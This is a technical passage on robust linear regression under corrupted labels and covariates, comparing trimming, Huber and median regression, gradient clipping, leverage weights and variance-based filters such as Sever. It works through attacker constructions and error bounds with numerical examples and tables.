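The theorem above gives exact recovery when the labels have no noise. With noise, the 2015 algorithm has an error of order σε according to some later papers, but of order σ according to Awasthi and colleagues. The second error is 100 times larger when 1% of the labels are false.

The 2015 theorem supports the larger figure. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², it bounds the error by a constant times σ, and the bound does not depend on ε. Both readings give zero when σ = 0, so they differ only when labels are noisy. The noisy version also has a stricter condition, 4√(Λ/λ) < 1. With Gaussian covariates and unlimited data, this holds only for trimmed fractions below about 0.6%.

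A bound of order σ is weak because it does not improve when the attacker changes fewer labels or when the sample grows, whereas ordinary least squares on clean data converges to w* as the sample grows. The weakness comes from the proof, which adds up the sizes of all n noise terms as if they all pushed the estimate in the same direction. Because the noise terms are uncorrelated with the covariates, they mostly cancel.

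Awasthi and colleagues proved a much better bound for a close relative of the algorithm, the iterative trimmed maximum likelihood estimator, which keeps the points that are most likely under the current model. For Gaussian noise these are the points with the smallest squared residuals, so the method is again trimmed least squares, but it also applies to counts and other labels for which squared error is a poor measure. The estimator first discards the εn labels of largest magnitude. In each round it then keeps the (1 − 2ε)n points that fit best and refits the model to them. It stops when a refit improves the average loss by less than ε².

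With sub-Gaussian covariates, Gaussian noise and about d/ε² points, the error is of order

σε log(1/ε).

For ε = 0.01 the expression is 0.046σ. An analysis published between the two papers had given σ√ε, or 0.1σ. But the stopping rule gives only a weak bound on running time. Every round except the last lowers a bounded loss by at least ε², so there can be on the order of 1/ε² rounds, or 10,000 at 1% corruption. The bound of Bhatia and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

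### How the better bound works

Let ŵ be the output, v = w* − ŵ, and e the length of v. When the algorithm stops, moving ŵ towards w* would barely improve the fit on the kept points. The sum of (y − x·ŵ)(x·v) over those points, divided by n, is therefore close to zero or negative. The proof splits this sum into one part from points with clean labels and another from points with corrupted labels.

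For an uncorrupted point, the residual y − x·ŵ equals x·v + z. By resilience, the uncorrupted points contribute about e², minus a noise term of order σε log(1/ε) · e. These points push ŵ towards w*, and the corrupted points that survived trimming must cancel this push.

How hard can they push? By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their contribution is at most the product of two square roots:

√(sum of squared residuals / n) × √(sum of (x·v)² / n),

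with both sums over the surviving false points. The second factor involves only their covariates, which are honest, so resilience bounds it by a constant times e√(ε log(1/ε)). (Under covariate corruption this step needs a filter that has cleaned the covariates beforehand.)

Trimming limits the first factor, which involves labels that the attacker wrote. The surviving false points cannot have a larger total squared residual than the honest points that the algorithm dropped, because swapping the two groups would then give a better-fitting set, which the algorithm would have chosen. The dropped honest points are a small group, so resilience bounds their total squared residual, and the first factor is at most of order (σ + e)√(ε log(1/ε)).

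Multiplying the two factors, comparing the result with e² and dividing by e gives

e ≤ constant × ε log(1/ε) × (σ + e),

which for small ε means that e is of order σε log(1/ε). Trimming thus sets its own threshold. A false label can survive only with a residual comparable to those of discarded honest points, and these shrink as w improves. The algorithm needs to know ε but does not have to estimate the current error, as adaptive clipping does.

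The error of trimming is within a factor of order log(1/ε) of the lower bound, which is of order σε. Awasthi and colleagues report that the best earlier result for sub-Gaussian covariates, which was for Huber regression, has a slightly smaller factor of √log(1/ε). The proven rates therefore give no reason to prefer trimming to Huber regression.

### False labels that are not outliers

The proof limits the harm that a surviving false label can do, but does not show that trimming finds the false labels. An attacker can escape detection by keeping each change within the range of ordinary noise, and is then limited only by the small size of the changes. If the attacker shifts a random 1% of the labels by 1.5σ, each in the direction that pushes w along a chosen u, the least-squares estimate moves by only 0.01 × 0.8 × 1.5σ = 0.012σ, where 0.8 is the average size of x·u. Shifting 40% of the labels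 in the same way moves the estimate by 0.48σ.

Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, tested trimming and Huber regression against conspicuous and inconspicuous label errors. In their main test, a linear model predicts the costs of the links in a 4 × 4 grid, and a program picks the cheapest route across it. They measure regret, the extra true cost of the chosen route over the best one. The conspicuous errors are random, drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 for each cost. The inconspicuous errors shift a whole vector of costs by a length of 1.5, in the direction that changes the best route with the smallest shift. They gave trimming the true fraction of corrupted labels. The table gives the average regret over 50 runs.

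| Method | Random errors, 20% of labels | Directed shifts, 40% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on clean labels | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| Least squares on corrupted labels | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| Huber regression | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| Trimming | 0.854 | 0.898 |

Trimming undid almost four fifths of the damage from random errors. When the shifts were directed, it more than doubled the damage and did worse than plain least squares in 84% of the runs. Huber regression also did worse than least squares on directed shifts, but by a smaller margin.

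Zhang and colleagues explain that the directed shifts are small compared with the ordinary noise in the labels, so trimming discarded clean points as often as corrupted ones. Trimming did worse than least squares because dropping 40% of the points this way makes the sample much smaller without reducing the share of false labels. It also ranks points by the length of the whole residual vector, in which a shift along a single direction is hard to detect. Huber regression keeps every point and only limits the large residuals, which were mostly ordinary noise, so it lost less information.

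These results do not contradict the theorems. A corrupted fraction of 40% is far beyond what any of them covers, and regret is not the same as error in w, since a small error in the costs can change the route and a large one may not. The two columns differ in both the corrupted fraction and the kind of error, so they do not isolate the effect of direction. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues reduced each shift to just enough to change the best decision, up to a fixed limit, and applied it to 30% of the labels. Least squares then did about as well on the corrupted labels as on clean ones. Shifts that small are invisible but do almost no harm. The practical danger is a large number of moderate shifts that all serve the same purpose.

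The table below compares proven guarantees against an attacker who changes only the labels. The errors omit constants, and the clipping entry also omits logarithmic factors.

| Method | Attacker and noise | Error | Tolerated fraction | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive residual clipping (Liu and colleagues) | Sees all data; sub-Gaussian noise | σε | Small constant, at most 10% and lower for large κ | About κ gradient steps for each halving of the squared error |
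| Huber regression (Dalalyan and Thompson) | Arbitrary false labels; Gaussian noise | σ√(d log(d/δ)/n) + σε log(n/δ) | ε log n below a small constant | One convex minimisation |
| Hard thresholding (Bhatia and colleagues) | Sees all data; no noise | 0 | 1/65 for Gaussian covariates | Least-squares fits, their number logarithmic in the accuracy |
| Hard thresholding (Bhatia and colleagues) | Sees all data; Gaussian noise | σ | About 0.6% for Gaussian covariates | As without noise |
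| Iterative trimmed likelihood (Awasthi and colleagues) | Sees all data; Gaussian noise | σε log(1/ε) | Small constant | Up to order 1/ε² least-squares fits when σ ≥ 1 |

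## How do corrupted covariates defeat clipping and trimming?

Every guarantee in the table above assumes honest covariates. In the five-point dataset with true slope 1, median regression ignored the false label at (2, −8) and returned the true slope. If the attacker instead replaces the whole point with (20, −20), the median fit minimises

4|w − 1| + 20|w + 1|,

where the four honest points supply the first term and the false point supplies the second. The minimum is at w = −1. The fitted line passes exactly through the false point and misses every honest point except the one at the origin. Median regression limits the effect of a residual to its sign, but it still multiplies that sign by the covariate, and the attacker has made the covariate ten times as large.

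### A covariate far from the rest

The same attack works on large samples. Suppose there is one standard normal covariate and the attacker places 1% of the data at the point (x₀, b·x₀), which lies on a false line of slope b. In median regression, the clean points pull on the slope with a force equal to the average of x times the sign of the residual, which cannot exceed the average of |x|, about 0.8. The corrupted points pull towards b with force 0.01x₀. Once x₀ passes 79, their pull is stronger at every slope other than b, so the fitted slope is exactly b, whatever value the attacker chose.

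Smaller values of x₀ do limited damage. The error is at most 0.13σ for x₀ = 10, 0.59σ for x₀ = 40 and 1.9σ for x₀ = 70, however far away b is. Huber regression with a fixed threshold θ also fails once x₀ exceeds 79, because the threshold multiplies both pulls equally. Its fitted slope then lies within θ/79 of b.

Statisticians describe such failures with the breakdown point, the smallest corrupted fraction that can carry an estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. Mizera and Müller (1999) compare this fraction for the two kinds of attacker in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*. If the attacker can change covariates, one point is enough to break any estimator that minimises a sum of convex losses of the residuals, which includes median and Huber regression as well as least squares.

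If the attacker can change only labels, the breakdown point depends on the covariates. For median regression, it is the smallest share of points that can make up at least half the total of |x·v| along some direction v. In the original five-point dataset, the covariates have sizes 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the attacker must falsify two of the five labels. With many Gaussian covariates, the most extreme 24% of points make up half the total along any direction, so the attacker must falsify about 24% of the labels. Huber regression has the same breakdown point to within one data point.

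Large covariates are an advantage when they are known to be clean. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, with a single clean covariate, the harm from corrupted labels is inversely proportional to the covariate's size. They therefore run median regression only on points with |x| above some cutoff t, which divides the attacker's contribution to the error by about t. If the attacker could also corrupt covariates, this cutoff would select the attacker's points.

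In practice, an analyst would probably notice a covariate 79 standard deviations from the mean. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, make this objection to the classical results, which assume that every point goes into the fit. In one dimension, capping the size of the covariates would also stop the attack, because with a cap of 5 the false points could pull with a force of at most 0.05.

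### Clipping both factors

Liu and colleagues' algorithm caps covariate lengths at a threshold Θ, in addition to its residual threshold θ. But in the running example, a cap that leaves the uncorrupted covariates unchanged must allow lengths of about 100, which is more than 79.

The attacker picks a unit vector v, sets every false covariate to 100v and gives all these points a label of, say, minus one million. The covariates pass the length cap unchanged, and clipping reduces the residuals to θ. Each false point then contributes the vector 100θv. These vectors are identical, so nothing cancels, and together they shift the average gradient by

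ε√d·θ,

or θ in the running example, compared with 0.029θ under label corruption.

With the adaptive threshold θ = 3(e + σ) and η = 1, the honest points bring w back to w* at each step and the false points push it away again. The new error is

3ε√d (e + σ),

which is 3(e + σ) in the running example. An initial error of 10σ becomes 33σ, then 102σ, then 309σ. The threshold makes matters worse, because it rises with the honest residuals and so lets the false points push harder. The growth stops only when w comes close to a parameter that fits the false labels, and the attacker decides how far away that is.

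A stable error has to satisfy e = 3ε√d (e + σ), which gives

e = σ · 3ε√d / (1 − 3ε√d).

This has a positive solution only when 3ε√d is below 1. For ε = 0.01, d must be below about 1,100, and for d = 10,000, ε must be below 1/300. The table shows the error for ε = 0.01. Its last column is for median regression, which clipping approaches as its fixed threshold becomes very low. In median regression, a false covariate of length √d has the same effect as x₀ = √d did in one dimension.

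| Dimension d | Adaptive clipping, θ = 3(e + σ) | Median regression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43σ | 0.13σ |
| 400 | 1.5σ | 0.26σ |
| 900 | 9σ | 0.41σ |
| 2,500 | no limit | 0.82σ |
| 10,000 | no limit | no limit |

A lower residual threshold therefore raises the tolerable dimension to about 6,200 but does not remove the dependence on d. Under label corruption, adaptive clipping would leave an error of about 0.095σ for large d.

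Lowering Θ does not help either. If Θ falls from 100 to 10, every honest covariate shrinks to a tenth of its length, and so do the average honest gradient and the attacker's contribution. The ratio of the attacker's contribution to the honest gradient stays the same, so descent only becomes slower. A larger step size would restore the speed, but it would scale up both contributions equally.

### Why the false points look ordinary

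The label of minus one million is convenient for the attacker but not necessary. Suppose that, at e = σ = 1, the false points have the covariate length (100), residual (1.4) and gradient length (140) of a typical honest point, but their gradients all point against the correction. Their total is 0.01 × 140 = 1.4, while the correction from the honest points has length 1, so the step goes the wrong way. No threshold on covariate length, residual or gradient length can remove the false points without also removing typical honest ones.

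Corrupted covariates can be distinguished from clean ones only along their shared direction v, where a corrupted covariate has a component of 100 and a clean one has a component of about 1. The analyst does not know v and would have to find it, for instance by searching for a direction in which the data have too much variance.

The attacker can also disguise the cluster. To make the false covariates average to zero, the attacker can place half of them at −100v and reverse the signs of their residuals. Every gradient stays the same because the two minus signs cancel. To avoid exact duplicates, the attacker can give each false covariate a component of length 71 along v and a random component of length 71 perpendicular to v. The total length is still 100, and the bias falls only from θ to 0.71θ.

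The same problem arises when estimating a mean. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) describes outliers in a tight cluster at distance √d from the mean, the same distance as the uncorrupted points. Filtering points one by one has little effect on these outliers, and they can shift the sample mean by an amount of order ε√d.

Replacing the average with a median does not solve this. Diakonikolas and Kane discuss two high-dimensional medians whose error can also reach order ε√d. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately, and each of the 10,000 results may be off by only about 0.01, but together these errors form a vector of length about 1. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, so every data point pulls it with the same force, however far away it is. If the estimate moves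 a distance δ from the true mean, the uncorrupted points pull it back with a force of about δ/√d, because most of their pull is at right angles to the displacement. Outliers in a single direction pull with force ε, so the two forces balance at δ = ε√d, which is again 1.

Clipping the whole gradient leaves the same gap. Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, proved a guarantee for norm clipping when an attacker replaces up to q of the T gradients with arbitrary vectors, after seeing each honest one. If the gradients have finite variance, the attacker's main contribution to the excess loss is of order

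R s √(q/T),

where R bounds the initial distance from the solution and s measures the random scatter of the whole gradient vector. This bound is finite, but s grows with √d. For R = σ = 1 and 1% of gradients replaced, s is at least about 140 in the running example, so the expression is about 14, before a constant of 256. The excess loss at the start is only 0.5. The theorem is therefore compatible with an attack that prevents any progress.

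### Where the proof for false labels fails

In the analysis of clipped descent, resilience still controls the contraction H, the sampling noise N and the clipping bias L, which involve only honest points.

The proof fails at the bound on A, the attacker's contribution. To obtain it, Liu and colleagues apply resilience to the covariates of the falsified points. This is valid when those covariates belong to the original sample and only their labels are new. If the attacker has invented the covariates, resilience gives no information about them. All that remains is the bound from adding up lengths,

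length of A ≤ εΘθ,

and the aligned attack reaches it exactly. In their discussion of assumptions, Liu and colleagues call label-only corruption "critical" for the algorithm. They write that an attacker who aligns the covariates would have to be met by a robust and private estimate of the mean gradient, which they leave outside the scope of their paper.

An attacker who corrupts covariates can also raise the cap on their length. The algorithm sets this cap, Θ, from the average squared length of the covariates in several groups, without trimming, because it is designed for clean covariates. If 1% of the covariates in each group have length one million, the average squared length rises from 10,000 to about 10 billion. The cap becomes about 1,000 times as high, and the bias the attacker can cause grows by the same factor. A trimmed average would prevent this, but the attack with covariates of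 length 100 would still work.

### Weighting points by leverage

Statisticians recognised the danger of leverage points long before anyone clipped gradients for privacy. In the 1970s they responded with generalised M-estimators, which reduce the weight of points with unusual covariates. Colin Mallows proposed in 1975 to multiply each clipped gradient in Huber regression by a weight, so that the condition for the solution becomes

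sum over i of h(xᵢ) · clip(rᵢ/σ̂) · xᵢ = 0,

where σ̂ is an estimate of the noise level and h(xᵢ) is small for unusual covariates. *Robust Linear Regression* (2014) points out that this also discounts honest leverage points that lie on the true line, which are especially informative. A variant by Schweppe replaces clip(rᵢ/σ̂) with clip(rᵢ/(h(xᵢ)σ̂)). For small residuals the two weights cancel, and the point keeps its full influence. For large ones the weight takes effect.

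A common choice of weight is √(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the point's leverage,

ℓ = xᵀ (sum of all xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ x.

Leverage compares a covariate with the spread of the whole dataset, including the false points, in the same direction. In the running example, the false covariates at 100v raise the average of (x·v)² from 1 to about 101, so their leverage is about 10,000/101 divided by n, or 99/n. The honest points have a leverage of about 10,000/n, which makes them about a hundred times more unusual than the false points by this measure.

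Moving the cluster of εn identical points farther away does not expose it. The added distance also increases the measured spread, so each point's leverage can never exceed 1/(εn). The average leverage in the dataset is d/n, so once ε exceeds 1/d, each point in the cluster has below-average leverage.

This arithmetic is specific to the ordinary leverage formula, but more robust measures of spread have a similar limit. *M-estimators of scatter* estimate a covariance matrix while giving less weight to distant points. *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (2014) credits Ricardo Maronna with the result that their breakdown point is at most 1/(d + 1). For the regression estimators themselves, Rousseeuw's *Least Median of Squares Regression* (1984) gives the same ceiling for the versions then in use, crediting Maronna, Bustos and Yohai (1979) among others. With 10,000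 covariates, the ceiling is 0.01%, a hundredth of the corruption in the running example. Davies shows in *Aspects of robust linear regression* that the Hampel–Krasker estimator, a well-known regression estimator of this kind, has a breakdown point of zero.

Rousseeuw demonstrated the problem with 50 simulated points and a model with two parameters, a slope and an intercept. Thirty good points followed the line y = x + 2 with a little noise, and 20 bad points formed a cluster around (7, 2). The bad points made up 40% of the data, deliberately above the ceiling of one third. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and the estimators of Huber, Mallows and Schweppe gave almost the same line. The largest least-squares residuals belonged to good points.

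Later estimators avoided the ceiling by making a residual's influence fall back towards zero as the residual grows, instead of staying at the clip, much as trimming does for extreme points. He, Simpson and Wang (2000), in *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators*, combined such a rule with leverage weights and obtained breakdown points that do not shrink with dimension and reach one half for the best estimator. However, the loss is no longer convex, so a search may end at the wrong minimum.

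### Trimming around a false line

Trimming discards the points with the largest residuals from the current fit. If the attacker has already determined that fit, those points are uncorrupted. This happens in the eight-point dataset from the previous section, with x = ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4 and true slope 1. Instead of changing two labels, the attacker now replaces the points at x = 1 and x = 2 with (10, −10) and (20, −20), which lie on a line of slope −1. The algorithm of Bhatia and colleagues again drops two points per round. The table gives each absolute residual, with the next two points to be dropped in bold.

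| Point | First fit (slope −0.80) | Second fit (slope −0.91) |
|---|---|---|
| (−4, −4) | **7.21** | **7.65** |
| (−3, −3) | 5.41 | 5.74 |
| (−2, −2) | 3.60 | 3.82 |
| (−1, −1) | 1.80 | 1.91 |
| (3, 3) | 5.41 | 5.74 |
| (4, 4) | **7.21** | **7.65** |
| (10, −10), false | 1.98 | 0.88 |
| (20, −20), false | 3.96 | 1.76 |

The algorithm drops the two most informative uncorrupted points, and the fit moves closer to the false line. After the second fit it drops the same two points again, so the algorithm stops at a slope of −0.91. With two corrupted labels and uncorrupted covariates, it had found the exact answer in three fits.

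The same thing happens in the running example if every corrupted covariate is 100v and the corresponding labels fit the parameter w* + bv exactly, with b = 10σ. The first least-squares fit lands 99% of the way from w* to w* + bv. The corrupted points then have residuals of about 9.8σ, slightly less than the typical clean residual. Trimming the largest 1% of residuals removes only points above about 26σ, all of which are clean. Later rounds refit the same kind of dataset and never remove a corrupted point.

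Starting from w = 0 and taking small gradient steps does not prevent the attack. The attacker can estimate the direction of w* from a large sample, use it as v, and give the false covariates 100v the label 0, so their residuals start at zero. With a step size of about 0.01, suited to the steepest direction of the corrupted data, descent stalls after about 1% of the distance to w*. There the gradients from the false and clean points balance, but the false points' residuals are still too close to typical for trimming to remove those points. A much larger first step could make their residuals large enough to trim, but that step size would be unstable if the false points stayed in the fit.

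These failures come from the search procedure. The exact least trimmed squares estimate, which is the best fit over all subsets of the required size, resists both attacks. In the eight-point dataset, a slope of 1 fits the six uncorrupted points with a total squared error of 0, while the six points the algorithm kept have a total of about 88. An exhaustive search over the 28 possible subsets would therefore select the uncorrupted points.

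In the running example, discarding the worst 1% of honest points instead of the false ones reduces the honest sum of squares by only about 8.5%. Moving from w* to the false parameter multiplies that sum by 1 + b²/σ², which is 101 for b = 10σ. For this attack, the false parameter can have a lower trimmed sum of squares than w* only if b is below about 0.3σ.

Rousseeuw proposed least trimmed squares and the closely related least median of squares, which minimises the median squared residual. Each can reach a breakdown point of almost 50% when the sample is large compared with the number of parameters, even if the attacker changes covariates. *Asymptotic Statistical Properties of Redescending M-estimators in Linear Models with Increasing Dimension* (2016) gives about 50% as the upper limit on the breakdown point of any regression-equivariant estimator, meaning one whose estimate changes by u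 when x·u is added to every label.

On the simulated data with 40% bad points, least median of squares gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09, close to the true values of 1 and 2. Rousseeuw also replaced four of 20 wood measurements with outliers and fitted a model with six parameters. Only one least-squares residual stood out, and it belonged to a good point. In the residuals from least median of squares, all four outliers stood out clearly.

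These estimates are hard to compute. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose which 10 of 1,000 points to discard. Rousseeuw's program for several covariates used brute-force minimisation and was slow even on small problems. Round-by-round trimming is faster but can stop at a local minimum, as in the eight-point example. Mizera and Müller warn that high breakdown is a property of the global minimum and that other solutions may be far less robust. They know of cases, for an estimator with a non-convex loss, where changing a single label sends a local solution to infinity while the global one stays put. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, researchers have proved hardness results for essentially all the classical robust estimators, so the difficulty in high dimensions is not just due to a lack of good search methods.

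## How does robust mean estimation repair the gradient?

Corrupted covariates that share a direction pass every check on single points, but they increase the variance of the gradients along that direction. Suppose that gradient descent in the running example has reached w*, so that the honest gradients average to zero, and that clipping caps every residual at θ = 3σ. Each false point then contributes the same vector, of length 300σ along v, and together the false points shift the average by 3σ. They also raise the variance along v from about σ² to about 0.01 × (300σ)² = 900σ².

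An attacker cannot shift the average without also increasing the variance. For 1% of the points to move the average by δ, they must lie about 100δ from the others along some direction. Variance is an average of squared distances from the mean, so these points add about 0.01 × (100δ)² = 100δ² to it, and doubling the shift quadruples the added variance.

The analyst also does not have to know v. The direction of largest variance is the top eigenvector of the gradients' covariance matrix, and repeatedly multiplying a vector by that matrix usually finds it in a modest number of passes over the data. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a more thorough method, which estimates the mean separately along many directions and then combines the results. For Gaussian data, its error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d, so the method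 would be far too slow to run in 10,000 dimensions.

The analyst can leave some corrupted points in, because those scattered in random directions mostly cancel in the average, even though they may look exactly like uncorrupted ones. Only corrupted points that lie in a similar direction can move the average far, and these also raise the variance.

### How variance limits bias

Split the gradients into an honest share 1 − ε with mean m_G and a false share ε with mean m_B. The overall mean is m = (1 − ε)m_G + εm_B, so the false points shift it by

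m − m_G = ε(m_B − m_G).

Let D be the length of m_B − m_G. Along the direction of this vector, the gap between the two groups alone contributes ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance of the whole set. If the variance in every direction is at most C, then D is at most √(C/(ε(1 − ε))), and the shift is at most

εD ≤ √(εC/(1 − ε)),

or about √(εC) for small ε. The dimension does not appear. With C = σ² and ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.1σ. With C = 900σ² it is 3σ, which the aligned attack actually achieves.

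The attacker may also have deleted honest points. The same inequality covers this, because deleting a fraction ε of a sample with variance at most C moves its mean by at most √(εC/(1 − ε)).

### The filter

An analyst who finds a variance of 900σ² knows that the average is unreliable and along which direction. The filter uses that direction to decide which points to discard. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, give a version with these steps:

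1. Compute the average gradient ḡ of the points still in use.
2. Find the unit vector v along which their gradients vary most.
3. If the variance along v is at most a few times what honest gradients could produce, return ḡ.
4. Otherwise, give each point the score ((g − ḡ)·v)².
5. Draw a random number between 0 and the largest score, discard every point whose score is at least that number, and go back to step 1.

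The random cutoff removes each point with probability proportional to its score, so the expected numbers of honest and false points removed are in the same ratio as the two groups' total scores. Let V be the variance along v, which equals the average score, and let C be the largest variance of the honest gradients. Honest points contribute at most C to V through their own spread, plus at most εV because the false points have moved ḡ away from the honest mean. The false points contribute the rest, at least V − C − εV. If V = 3C and ε = 0.01, honest points contribute at most 1.03C and false points at least 1.97C, so the round removes nearly twice as many false points as honest ones on average.

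The proof in *Sever* uses a higher threshold, about 12 times the honest variance, partly to allow for honest points lost in earlier rounds. The proof tracks the number of false points still present plus the number of honest points removed. This total starts at no more than εn and does not rise on average, so with probability at least 9/10 it never exceeds 10εn. In that case, the filter discards at most 11εn points, or 11% of the data in the running example, although the typical loss is much smaller.

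In the first round on the example, the average ḡ is 3σ along v. Every false gradient is 297σ away from it, so each has a score of about 88,000σ². The honest gradients have an average score of 10σ², with σ² from their own variance and 9σ² from the displaced average. All the false points share the largest score, so the first cutoff removes them all. It removes an honest point with an average probability of about 1 in 8,800, and in more than 99% of draws it removes none. The variance then falls back to about σ² and the filter stops.

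Disguises that defeat simpler checks do not bring the variance below a threshold of 3σ². Splitting the cluster between 100v and −100v leaves the variance at 900σ², and adding random components at right angles to v lowers it only to about 450σ². To get below the threshold, the attacker has to move the false gradients from 300σ to about 14σ along v, where they shift the average by only 0.14σ.

### The condition on honest data

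If the honest gradients had a large variance in some direction, the filter would discard honest points there. It therefore needs a condition on them, which Diakonikolas and Kane call stability. For honest data with mean μ and variance 1 in every direction, a sample is stable with parameters ε and δ if every subset of at least a 1 − ε share satisfies two inequalities for every unit vector v:

- the average of v·(x − μ) is within δ of 0, and
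- the average of (v·(x − μ))² is within δ²/ε of 1.

A set of data vectors, such as gradients, is stable if its mean and variance are both resilient, with the two tolerances tied to each other. If a stable set is corrupted and the resulting sample has variance at most 1 + λ in every direction, the sample's mean is within a constant times δ + √(ελ) of μ. The earlier inequality attributed all of the variance to the corrupted points, but this one attributes only the excess λ to them, because the uncorrupted points are known to account for the rest.

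How small δ can be depends on the tails of the data. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1, about d/ε samples give δ of order √ε, and no method can do better in general. For example, suppose one honest value in 100 is 10 and the rest are 0, which gives a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99. If an attacker replaces the tens with zeros, the data look the same as an honest sample with mean 0, and no method can tell the two cases apart. For sub-Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, about d/ε² samples give δ of order ε√log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, this is about 0.02, compared with 0.1 for √ε.

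A few extreme but uncorrupted values can make data with very heavy tails fail the stability condition. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) proves that a random sample from a distribution with a finite covariance matrix still contains a large stable subset. The filter can treat the remaining points as corrupted, and it reaches nearly the best possible rate without modification.

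Gradients in linear regression have heavier tails than the covariates because each gradient is a covariate times a residual. In the Gaussian case, this raises the achievable error from ε√log(1/ε) to ε log(1/ε), which is 0.046 for ε = 0.01. Knowing the tails still helps to detect corruption. When w = w*, fewer than one in a million uncorrupted gradients have a component beyond 14σ in a given direction, so a cluster containing 1% of the points at that distance stands out, even though the variance stays below a threshold of 3σ².

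### Robust gradient descent

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, start from the observation that the gradient gradient descent needs is simply the mean of a random vector. They therefore keep the descent and replace the plain average in each step with a robust estimate of the mean. (Pensia and colleagues instead filter the covariates alone, before the regression.)

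The honest gradients spread more widely when w is far from w*. For standard Gaussian covariates, their covariance matrix is

(e² + σ²)I + (w − w*)(w − w*)ᵀ,

so their largest variance is 2e² + σ². A robust estimate of the mean gradient is therefore rough at the start and becomes more accurate as w improves. Adaptive clipping relied on the same effect, but only for honest covariates.

Putting the filter into the running example gives explicit numbers. Let it stop once the variance in every direction is at most 3(2e² + σ²), and suppose that it discards no more than 1% of the points by mistake, in addition to the 1% that the attacker deleted. The surviving false points can then shift the estimate by at most 0.174√(2e² + σ²), and the missing honest points by at most 0.143√(2e² + σ²). With η = 1, a perfect gradient would land on w*, so the new error is just the error in the gradient:

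e_new ≤ 0.32√(2e² + σ²).

Starting from 10σ, the bound on the error falls to 4.5σ, 2.1σ, 1.0σ and 0.55σ, and settles at 0.36σ. With clipping alone, the same starting error grew at every step under the aligned attack. The bound holds even for the worst attack the filter could miss, and it does not depend on the dimension. By the same calculation, the descent converges as long as ε is below about 4.7%, whereas clipping with d = 10,000 required ε below 1/300, or about 0.33%.

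The threshold depends on e and σ, which the analyst does not know. With identity covariance, the analyst can estimate e² + σ² here too, using the trimmed average of squared residuals from Liu and colleagues, because 1% of false points can barely change that average, whatever their covariates.

Prasad and colleagues prove convergence for any estimator whose error is at most αe + β. Let a and b be the smallest and largest variance of the covariates along any direction. With the step size η = 2/(a + b), the error after one step satisfies

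e_new ≤ ((b − a)/(b + a) + ηα) e + ηβ.

The factor in front of e is below 1 exactly when α < a, and repeating the step then reduces the error to β/(a − α). For robust mean estimation, α is of order b√ε and β is of order σ√(bε), so the final error is of order σ√ε when the covariates are well conditioned.

The condition α < a limits the corrupted fraction to about 1/κ², where κ = b/a is the condition number. Adil and colleagues explain that if the largest variance is 1, the gradient estimate can be off by about √ε·e, while the true gradient, Σ(w − w*), has length only e/κ in a low-variance direction. For κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, the error can be ten times as long as the gradient, so the step may go the wrong way.

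Prasad and colleagues use an earlier method by Lai, Rao and Vempala instead of the filter. It discards gross outliers and splits the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. It takes the plain average in the low-variance half, where this is safe, and repeats the procedure on the other half until one dimension is left. This adds a factor of √log d to the error, about 3 for d = 10,000, and tightens the limit on ε to order 1/(κ² log d). Their proof covers Huber contamination and uses a fresh batch of data for every step, which they regard as a convenience of the analysis.

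In the simulations, 10% of the points were false, with label 0 and covariates drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation d in every coordinate, compared with 1 for the genuine points. The errors of least squares, Huber regression and hard thresholding grew with the dimension, but the error of robust gradient descent did not. The false covariates were about d times as long as the genuine ones, so a simple length check would have found them. The experiment supports the claim about dimension but does not test the harder case of false points with covariates of ordinary length.

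Their experiment with photographs is closer to label corruption. They reconstructed faces from 20 standard component images after covering part of each photograph with random blocks. The component images are the covariates, which remained intact, and the covered pixels are false labels. Robust gradient descent had an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.175 for hard thresholding, 0.21 for least squares, and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction. The blocks covered up to 28% of the pixels, far more than any guarantee for trimming allows.

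### Filtering after the fit

Running a filter at every gradient step is slow because each run needs several passes over all the data. Sever, the algorithm that gives the 2018 paper its name, runs the filter only after a complete fit. It fits the model by ordinary least squares, computes every point's gradient at the solution, and filters the points by those gradients. It repeats these steps until the filter removes nothing.

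At a least-squares solution, the average gradient is zero because the honest and false gradients cancel, so the false ones can still be large. If the error w − w* has length e, the honest 99% of gradients average to w − w*, and the false 1% must average to −99(w − w*) to balance them. The false gradients then contribute about 0.01 × (99e)² = 98e² to the variance, much more than the honest gradients' variance of 2e² + σ² unless e is small. If we treat the honest averages as exact, a filter with a threshold of three times the honest variance can stop only when e is below about 0.15σ.

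This is how Sever withstands the attack that defeated round-by-round trimming. After the first fit, which has an error of 9.9σ, the false points' residuals of 9.8σ look ordinary, but their gradients have length 100 × 9.8σ = 980σ along v. Honest gradients average 9.9σ in that direction, with a standard deviation of 14σ. The first round of filtering removes all the false points and, on average, about 0.03% of the honest ones, and the next fit lands near w*.

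Sever's theoretical drawback is that its proof needs a single set of honest points whose gradients behave well at every possible w. For linear regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues establish this only with about d⁵/ε² samples, which is 10²⁴ in the running example. The proof for filtering at every step can use a different set for each w. In practice, Diakonikolas and colleagues prefer Sever because it usually needs only a few refits and works with existing, optimised fitting software.

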